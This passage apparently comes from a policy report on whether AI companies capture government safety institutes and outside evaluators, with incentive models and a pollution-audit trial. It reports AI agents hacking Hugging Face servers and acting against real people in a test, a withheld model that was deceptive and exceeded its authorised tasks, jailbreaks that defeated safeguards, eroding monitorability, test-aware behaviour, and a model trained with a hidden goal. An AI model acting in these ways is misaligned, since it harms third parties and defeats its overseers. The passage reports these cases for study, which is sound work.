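Funding civil society groups to add more citations to their comments would probably achieve little, because they already cite more than businesses do in comments of equal length. Fan and Yao argue that the main inequality lies in who can identify, understand and contest the duties that matter, which suggests funding specialists who can follow a rule from start to finish. Joint submissions may also be worth funding. Maraam Dwidar, whose work the Niskanen Center discusses, found that coalitions representing diverse organisations are especially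 successful at getting agencies to change rules.

Deciding what the advocate should argue for would be harder, since people disagree about what the public interest requires of AI rules. A president who appointed the advocate could also choose an ally of the industry. California's approach reduces both problems by letting several groups with different views claim their costs, but the groups have to wait for the money, and the regulator decides whose contribution was useful. Whoever represents the public would also need a right to attend the meetings that companies attend, and access to unreleased models to check developers' claims about them.

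## Government AI safety institutes and their dependence on companies

A government needs access to an unreleased model to check its developer's claims about it. Britain and the United States each have a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI, but neither can force a company to hand anything over. Companies provide access by agreement and can withdraw it.

### The two institutes

The British institute began in spring 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The institute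 is a directorate of the science department, so it answers to ministers.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute during the same summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement and has little history of enforcement.

The British and American institutes both changed their names and remits in 2025. In February the British science secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for testing, and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American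 technology. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that CAISI's evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The American body's name changed again in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported.

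| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Head in late 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

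The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

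### A pre-release test, step by step

The first joint British and American tests, in late 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not say who would make the final decision on publication. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early access to their models.

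Safety institutes mostly rely on companies to tell them when a model is worth testing. The AI Security Institute once considered using training computation to decide which systems to test, but acknowledged that this could miss dangerous ones. The institute would also have needed the companies' figures for how much computation they had used.

The company usually gives the institute online access to a near-final version of the model, which stays on the company's own servers. It may also provide a version without some safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. But the company may keep changing the model, so the public may get a slightly different version from the one the institute tested.

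The institutes said only that the time for both tests was limited. Because the company sets the release date, it in effect decides how long the testers have.

The institutes report their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. They don't certify models as safe. They published their o1 findings 13 days after OpenAI released the model, and their Claude findings 28 days after Anthropic released it. Anyone deciding whether to use Claude in its first four weeks therefore lacked the finding that known techniques could get around most of the safeguards the US institute tested.

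Much of what the public learns about later tests comes from summaries that the tested company writes and publishes in the documentation for its model.

Mehta proposes a way to make weak access visible. He would multiply the hours each group spends testing a model by one weight for its independence and another for its access:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access.

Mehta's provisional access weights are 1.0 for the model's full internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for a connection with raised usage limits and 0.2 for an ordinary connection. A fully independent institute that spends 1,000 hours on an ordinary connection therefore gets credit for 200. The company's own team, with full access, would get 400 for the same hours even if its independence counted for only 0.4. Mehta doesn't claim to have measured these weights, but they illustrate how an outside tester with poor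 access may find less than a biased insider. External evaluators, including national institutes, often get less access than a company's own testers.

### The gap in expertise

Institutes need people who can judge what companies show them, and the companies want to hire the same people. The figures below are from 2025, and the companies have grown a great deal since.

| | Institute | Company |
|---|---|---|
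| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical jobs at the UK institute | $555,000 plus shares for OpenAI's head of preparedness |
| Headcount | More than 100 technical staff at the UK institute | About 3,000 people at OpenAI in the middle of the year |
| Computing power | 5,448 advanced chips in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the UK institute shares | About 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus data centre |

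The pay comparison slightly overstates the companies' advantage, since it sets a range of jobs against one senior post. The headcounts are not quite comparable because OpenAI's includes its sales staff. But the British institute is well funded compared with the US centre. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. If an American tester costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the US centre's entire budget would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers.

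The gap in computing power, about 37 to one, matters less than it seems because testing a model takes far less computation than training it. The company also runs the model during the test, which saves the institute money but means the company could withhold the computing power the test needs.

More money can't fully close the gap between government institutes and AI companies, because a company's researchers have watched the model develop for months and know which experiments failed. An equally talented outside tester starts with the finished model and has limited time to test it.

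### When silence pays

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole worked out when an agency in this position will keep quiet. In their model, a legislature regulates a monopoly whose costs may be high or low, and only the monopoly knows which. A low-cost monopoly would like to pass for a high-cost one, because the legislature would then allow it more money than it needs and it could keep the difference. The legislature employs an agency to find out what the costs are. Sometimes the agency obtains proof that they are low, which it can hide but can't forge.

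Let G be what the firm gains if the agency hides the proof. The firm can share this gain with the officials, but favours of this kind are inefficient, since they have to be secret or disguised. Giving officials something worth $1 costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste. Let s be the reward that officials get for disclosing the proof. Silence pays when

G > (1 + λ) × s.

Suppose an institute finds a flaw that would delay a model's release by 60 days, and the company expects the model to earn $5 million a day. The institute's silence would be worth up to $300 million to the company, or less if customers would buy later anyway or the government might ignore the finding. If every dollar of benefit to officials costs the company three dollars (λ = 2), the company could offer them benefits worth up to $100 million, which is ten times the US centre's annual budget of $10 million.

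In Laffont and Tirole's model, one of the government's two remedies is to reward disclosure until s reaches G / (1 + λ), which is $100 million here. No government will pay testers that much, but part of the reward can take other forms, such as promotion, a protected budget or professional credit for a published discovery. Testers lose that credit if the government stops them from publishing.

The other remedy is to reduce the gain from silence. If a rule allowed the company to release the model after ten days with the dangerous feature switched off, that gain would fall to at most $50 million, and the reward needed to match it would fall to about $17 million. In July 2025 CAISI found a way to take over a computer session run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. At $5 million a day, hiding such a flaw would have been worth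 at most $5 million, and OpenAI itself later published an account of the episode.

Lowering the stakes has a drawback. In the original model, when the government reduces what a firm can gain by hiding low costs, it also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. With AI, a shorter delay leaves less time to fix flaws. If a flaw really does need 60 days to fix, shortening the delay to reduce the company's temptation would mean releasing a dangerous system.

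The model also predicts that any suppressed findings will be unfavorable to the company, because it has no reason to suppress proof that its AI system is safe. If capture occurs, an institute's published results will therefore look better than its full set of results, even if each one is accurate.

### The threat of lost access

A company can legally refuse to share its next model with either institute, with little harm to itself, so it has little need for bribery, and there is no public evidence that any company has bribed either one. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given the British institute access to models before release, five months after they agreed at the Bletchley summit to work with governments on testing.

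With this threat in place of a bribe, the condition changes. Let V be the value that the institute puts on future access, and p the increase in the chance of losing it if the institute discloses the finding. Silence pays when

p × V > s.

Suppose an institute expects to test four more models from a company, and values each test at 10 points and disclosure of today's finding at 15. It then has 40 points of access to lose, and will keep quiet if it thinks disclosure raises the chance of losing that access by more than 37.5 percentage points. The company's $300 million no longer appears in the condition because the company doesn't have to pay anybody, so the money only explains why it would make the threat.

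Officials who fear losing access may soften a finding before anybody complains. The public would be as badly informed as if the company had complained, but an investigator would have no letter of complaint to find. This would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it unless the company had set out to create the fear.

Several things weaken a company's threat to withdraw from testing. A company that withdraws gives up free expert testing and has to explain itself to ministers. It also can't easily stop an institute from testing a model after release, when anyone can buy access. An institute can make withdrawal less likely by leaving out names. In May 2024 the British institute published tests of five models identified only by colours, and reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all of them. The results were important to the government and researchers, but customers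 could not tell which products to avoid.

In September 2025 CAISI published a blunt evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so it could not have withdrawn CAISI's access. This fits the theory that institutes are more willing to criticize companies they don't depend on for access, but the administration also wanted to show that American AI was better than Chinese AI, which would explain the report's bluntness equally well.

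### Tai's case for a persuadable official

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argues that it is generally a mistake to protect an institute by choosing officials whom companies cannot influence at all. In his model, an industry captures an official by spending money and effort to shift the official's preferences toward its own. Some of this effort, such as entertainment, only changes the official's mind, but some also produces information that makes policy better. An industry has less reason to produce that information if it can't hope to influence the official.

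Tai concludes that a legislature should want an official who is open to the useful kind of influence but starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is. For example, a legislature might want a strictness of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it appoints someone at 5 and the industry's evidence moves that person two points, policy ends up at 3. If it appoints someone at 7, the same evidence brings policy to 5. An official at 5 whom the industry could not influence would also set policy at 5, but with less information about whether 5 was sensible.

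Tai illustrates the argument with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the argument also fits safety institutes well. Companies give the institutes access to their models partly because they hope to be understood. Britain's AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Such projects may give its staff knowledge they couldn't get from a formal inspection, but may also make them reluctant to embarrass their collaborators.

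The recommendation is hard to apply. Whoever appoints the official has to judge in advance how much companies will sway them. A company can also choose which information to produce, so an official may learn a lot about risks the company has already solved. An institute that took Tai's advice would be friendly toward companies that opened up their models and noticeably colder toward those that only sent invitations.

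### Critical findings from the British institute

The British institute's recent publications are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the institute examined whether a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Such a monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The institute had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, and had since tracked the properties that make oversight possible. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

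Taylor and colleagues drew these results from tests that companies had allowed before release. They also wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The companies had therefore provided the access that made possible a report unflattering to their products.

The institute's directors were similarly direct in November, when they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. The warning was presumably unwelcome to the companies that sell those systems.

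The AI Security Institute has also disclosed its own failures, reporting in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, limited the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that the institute could resume most of the work by 1 October. The disclosure is weaker evidence of independence than the monitoring report, because an institute that had given up its independence might still admit its own mistakes, but it does suggest that staff can publish bad news.

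However, none of these documents blocked or delayed a particular release. The monitoring report describes trends across frontier models, and a warning about the whole industry does little harm to any one company. Laffont and Tirole's theory applies most strongly to a finding that would delay one valuable product, and the public has no way of knowing how the institute handles such findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute uses its findings to strengthen safeguards in partnership with companies. A private warning followed by a quick repair may be the best outcome for everyone, but the public would also hear nothing if the company refused to make the repair.

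A list of the tests the institute had carried out, with dates and the number of serious findings, would help. So would a comparison of its draft and published reports, along with any comments companies sent in between.

### Secrecy at the American centre

The American record is worse. In June 2026, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the centre had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

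The administration has also kept most of its voluntary testing framework secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, Hale (2026) reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages, but most of the framework's content remained unknown, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later declined to produce key documents despite having reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

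In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides evidence from the government it serves. That does not quite describe the centre, which is silent toward the public but may be telling the White House everything. Its staff are closer to the White House than before. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that it could politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry.

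The same government has shown that it can hurt a developer badly. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for reasons of national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic then disabled them for all customers. A captured government would be unlikely to do this to a leading company, although it might do it to one company as a favour to another. The order also gives companies more reason to want adverse findings kept quiet. If such a finding can take a product off the market, a company could lose more than the 60-day delay in the example suggests.

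### Politicians changed the remits

Political leaders made all the changes of name and remit, so showing capture requires evidence that companies got them to do it. There is little such evidence for Britain. Kyle announced the new name together with a government agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, but it isn't obvious what Anthropic would gain if the institute gave up work on bias and kept testing for dangerous capabilities, since the capability tests are more likely than the bias work to delay its models. A simpler explanation is that Britain wanted good relations with the new US administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris three days before the announcement.

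The American change more closely matches a company's request. In March 2025 OpenAI's letter on the AI Action Plan proposed remaking the safety institute to run a voluntary partnership and give companies a single point of contact with the federal government. Three months later Lutnick gave CAISI much the same job. This is decent evidence of intent and action by a company, and the letter could plausibly have influenced the decision. But the administration had turned against Biden's AI safety policy before OpenAI wrote its letter, and it opposed regulation in many industries unrelated to OpenAI. It would probably have weakened or abolished the institute anyway, and OpenAI's proposal may have helped to save it.

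Companies have often wanted the American institute to be stronger. In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among more than 60 organisations that asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. By August 2026 OpenAI was again asking policymakers for more money and support for the centre. The companies may also have a selfish motive, since a friendly federal tester would help them argue that states needn't test models themselves. Still, OpenAI's repeated requests make it difficult to accuse the industry of depriving the centre of resources.

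Nothing public so far shows that a company asked for the centre's reports to end. The official reason was national security, and detailed descriptions of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help attackers. That would justify removing some details, but hardly ending all reports about how safely models perform. Secrecy benefits any company with a bad result, as well as an administration that prefers to avoid awkward questions. The order and any earlier messages from companies would show whose idea it was.

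By the capture test, the British institute looks dependent but not captured. American policy has moved away from public scrutiny, and a company asked for part of the change in remit, but political control explains more of the record than company influence does. That may not reassure the public, because a centre that answers informally to the White House could be lenient with the president's friends in the industry and harsh toward everyone else.

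### A legal right to test

A government institute that wants to test an AI model before its release needs either the company's permission or a law that requires access, because it can't buy an unreleased model. By comparison, the US road safety agency crashes new cars into walls and publishes the results, and it doesn't need the manufacturer's goodwill because it can buy the cars from a dealer.

A legal right of access would remove most of the companies' leverage over an institute. In the earlier example, the institute stood to lose four future tests, worth 40 points in total. If a statute guaranteed three of them, the company could threaten only the fourth, worth 10 points. The institute would then disclose a finding worth 15 points even if it were certain to lose the fourth test.

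The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. A company whose only product earns $5 million a day has a turnover of about $1.8 billion a year, so the maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be about $55 million. If the company thought a test had more than an 18 percent chance of causing a $300 million delay, it would do better to refuse and pay the fine. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale is therefore the more serious threat. But as Mehta points out, models that companies build purely for internal use remain largely outside the Act.

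In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced them by December 2026. Such a law would need to guarantee testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, a minimum period for testing and enough use of the company's computers to run the tests. If the law granted only a right of access, a company could comply by opening an ordinary connection to a heavily restricted version three days before release.

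Forcing companies to give access might also make the institute lose some of the help it now gets. Companies that volunteer access also answer questions and suggest where to look, while a company under orders may send everything through its lawyers. This is a version of Tai's point, and it is why some writers would keep the British institute separate from any regulator. A regulator could have the power to demand a model and pass it to the institute for testing. The institute's staff could then stay on reasonable terms with the company's engineers, who would know that refusing them meant dealing with the regulator.

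A legal right of access would have done little to keep the American centre publishing reports, since companies were already giving it access to their models when it stopped. A statute could require the centre to publish a summary of each test within a fixed time, with an exception for details that would help an attacker, and could give its director a fixed term. Congress would also have to fund the work, because on $10 million a year the centre could have the right to test more models than its staff could examine.

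## Safety tests that companies design, run or pay for

Government institutes test only some frontier models, so most information about a model's dangers comes from its developer. The developer usually writes the safety standard, chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. It may also invite outsiders to check part of the work. When a law relies on these tests, a company that controls them partly controls how the law applies to it.

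### From a company's document to a legal duty

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when no law required one, and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model counts as High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

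OpenAI chooses the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. But OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

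California's SB 53 legally requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether a model reaches them and decides whether to release it. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

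California's SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. Suppose a company's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model scores above 80 on a test of laboratory skills, and a new model scores 85. If the company releases the model without the safeguards, California can fine it. But if the company first raises the threshold to 90, and publishes the change and a reason within 30 days, it can lawfully release the same model. SB 53 would also have allowed a larger change that OpenAI made in 2025, before the bill became law, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability.

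### Enforceable promises or a diversion

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use technical safety work to influence the law. Some of this work helps them stay outside existing rules, as when a company trains on synthetic data and says that privacy law no longer applies. Other work, including safety evaluations, steers regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Legislators may then focus on whether a company ran its tests properly and overlook whether those were the right tests, or whether the company should pay for the harm its product does.

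The history of SB 53 gives this argument some support, because California considered liability and outside audits but adopted neither.

The best defence of company frameworks is that they gave legislators something to enforce. A state with few AI experts would have struggled to write its own thresholds, but it could require every large developer to set some and punish those that ignored them. A company that once could have quietly dropped a promise must now explain the change in public. The EU's code of practice also builds on company frameworks, adding four risks that companies must assess and a duty to seek outside evaluation. Voluntary frameworks can therefore lead to stricter regulation as well as substitute for it.

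METR, a non-profit evaluator then called ARC Evals, also promoted these safety frameworks in 2023, so the idea did not come only from companies. Showing capture would require evidence that companies adopted the frameworks to prevent stronger rules.

### What outside evaluators get to see

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known third-party evaluators. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits and model access from them. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic grants and now also offers a commercial monitoring product, so the companies it tests are potential customers.

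Evaluators have usually seen a model shortly before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Although the companies could not dictate METR's conclusions, they could withhold evidence that readers would need to check them.

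In September 2026, after Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised them ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and the assessors have described some of their own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
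|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
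| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The publication terms give OpenAI less control than a veto would. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If something important is removed, Apollo can tell readers how that weakens the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

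Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns from conversations with staff. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs the company's confirmation or records that show the gap. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to attest to something.

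Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's part of the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

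Even with generous terms, the assessors depend on OpenAI because it decides whether the pilot continues. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it.

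### A benchmark that its funder could read

The dispute over FrontierMath shows that secret funding can damage trust in a test even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The next month OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 percent. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark at that point, but the arrangement drew attention only after a complaint in an online forum in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

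OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

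The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems, so the gap between the two results does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders could not tell whether these differences or cheating explained the gap, because OpenAI had seen the questions, reported the first result and controlled when its funding was disclosed.

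FrontierMath measures mathematical ability and no law depends on it, so this was not regulatory capture. The same contract for a test of biological risk would be more serious. Epoch's solution was to withhold about 50 problems from OpenAI. Legislators could require that any test that triggers a legal duty include similarly withheld problems, and that whoever paid for the test be disclosed immediately.

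### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

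OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

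Korbak disagrees. He wrote that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

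Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a vague rule more harshly when the result has embarrassed it. Contact with METR does not explain all three cases. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason concerned an executive's email account, which she could still open because the company had not removed her access. The written policy that applied in August and the messages OpenAI objected to would settle much of the dispute about Korbak.

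Without those documents, the public can't conclude that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an evaluator. But other employees may be affected whatever OpenAI's reasons were. An evaluator with a few months inside a company relies on staff to tell it which records matter, and staff who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. METR could miss information this way even if nobody alters its report, so the letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations.

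The researchers' worst fear has not come true. Six weeks after the first reports of the dismissals, OpenAI included METR in its pilot and announced plans for two assessments. The limits on using what employees say give some support to their other fear, that access would narrow, but nobody has shown that the dismissals caused those limits.

### A model that failed its maker's tests

A company's own tests can also cost it money. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

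OpenAI probably would not have let a test stop a major product if it designed its tests only to reassure people. This is good evidence that internal testing can constrain a company, but weaker evidence that it will do so reliably. OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful two months after the Hugging Face attack, and it did not go long without a new model, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public can also learn that a company held back a model, if the company or the press reveals it, but cannot see whether the company loosened a threshold to release another. Companies could address that doubt by filing their thresholds with a regulator before testing begins.

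### The Gujarat experiment

AI developers choose most of their outside evaluators, and companies in other industries usually choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence on whether this matters, from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The state certified auditors, made them requalify every two years and could ban them for false reports. It also barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could buy a report for less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

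The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories reported paying.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
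- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also inspected a sample of these factories unannounced, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

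Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much lower ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors' readings had been too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the new system reduced that error by 50 to 70 percent.

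About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully about factories that had not chosen them than about factories that had. Replacing dishonest auditors would therefore not have been enough to fix the old system.

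Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures. Average pay rose by only 21,000 rupees, so an average auditor could still have made more money by inventing them. The random checks and the factory's loss of the power to hire and dismiss auditors probably made the difference, but the trial introduced all the changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

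### What carries over to AI

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the incentive they studied also exists in AI. An evaluator that wants another contract or invitation has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Even honest staff may word an uncertain finding gently or agree to leave a difficult question out of scope.

The biggest difference between testing pollution and testing AI models is that pollution is easier to measure. Two engineers can take samples from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit. Evaluators have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive people, so two honest teams may reach different answers. Paying teams when their results agree could then reward whoever copied the usual method.

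AI is easier to check than pollution in one respect, because a company can preserve an exact copy of a model for a second team, while pollution changes between visits. An inspector could also plant a known flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Randomly assigning evaluators would therefore do little good if they could use the model only as ordinary users do.

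Gujarat's factories knew the dates of their audits, so they could run their filters harder on those days. AI tests have a similar problem, because the model itself may behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators can reduce this by examining records of the model's ordinary use inside the company, as Apollo plans to do.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps as few evaluators capable of examining them, so an evaluator assigned at random would soon get the same company again. Around 30 percent of the factories in the trial also submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did not clearly improve this. Better auditors cannot help if a company refuses to take part, and American developers are still free to refuse.

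The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could close factories or cut off their electricity. Truthful reports about AI might change little in California, where fines are small, unless customers or legislators act on them.

### Licensed verifiers and assigned ones

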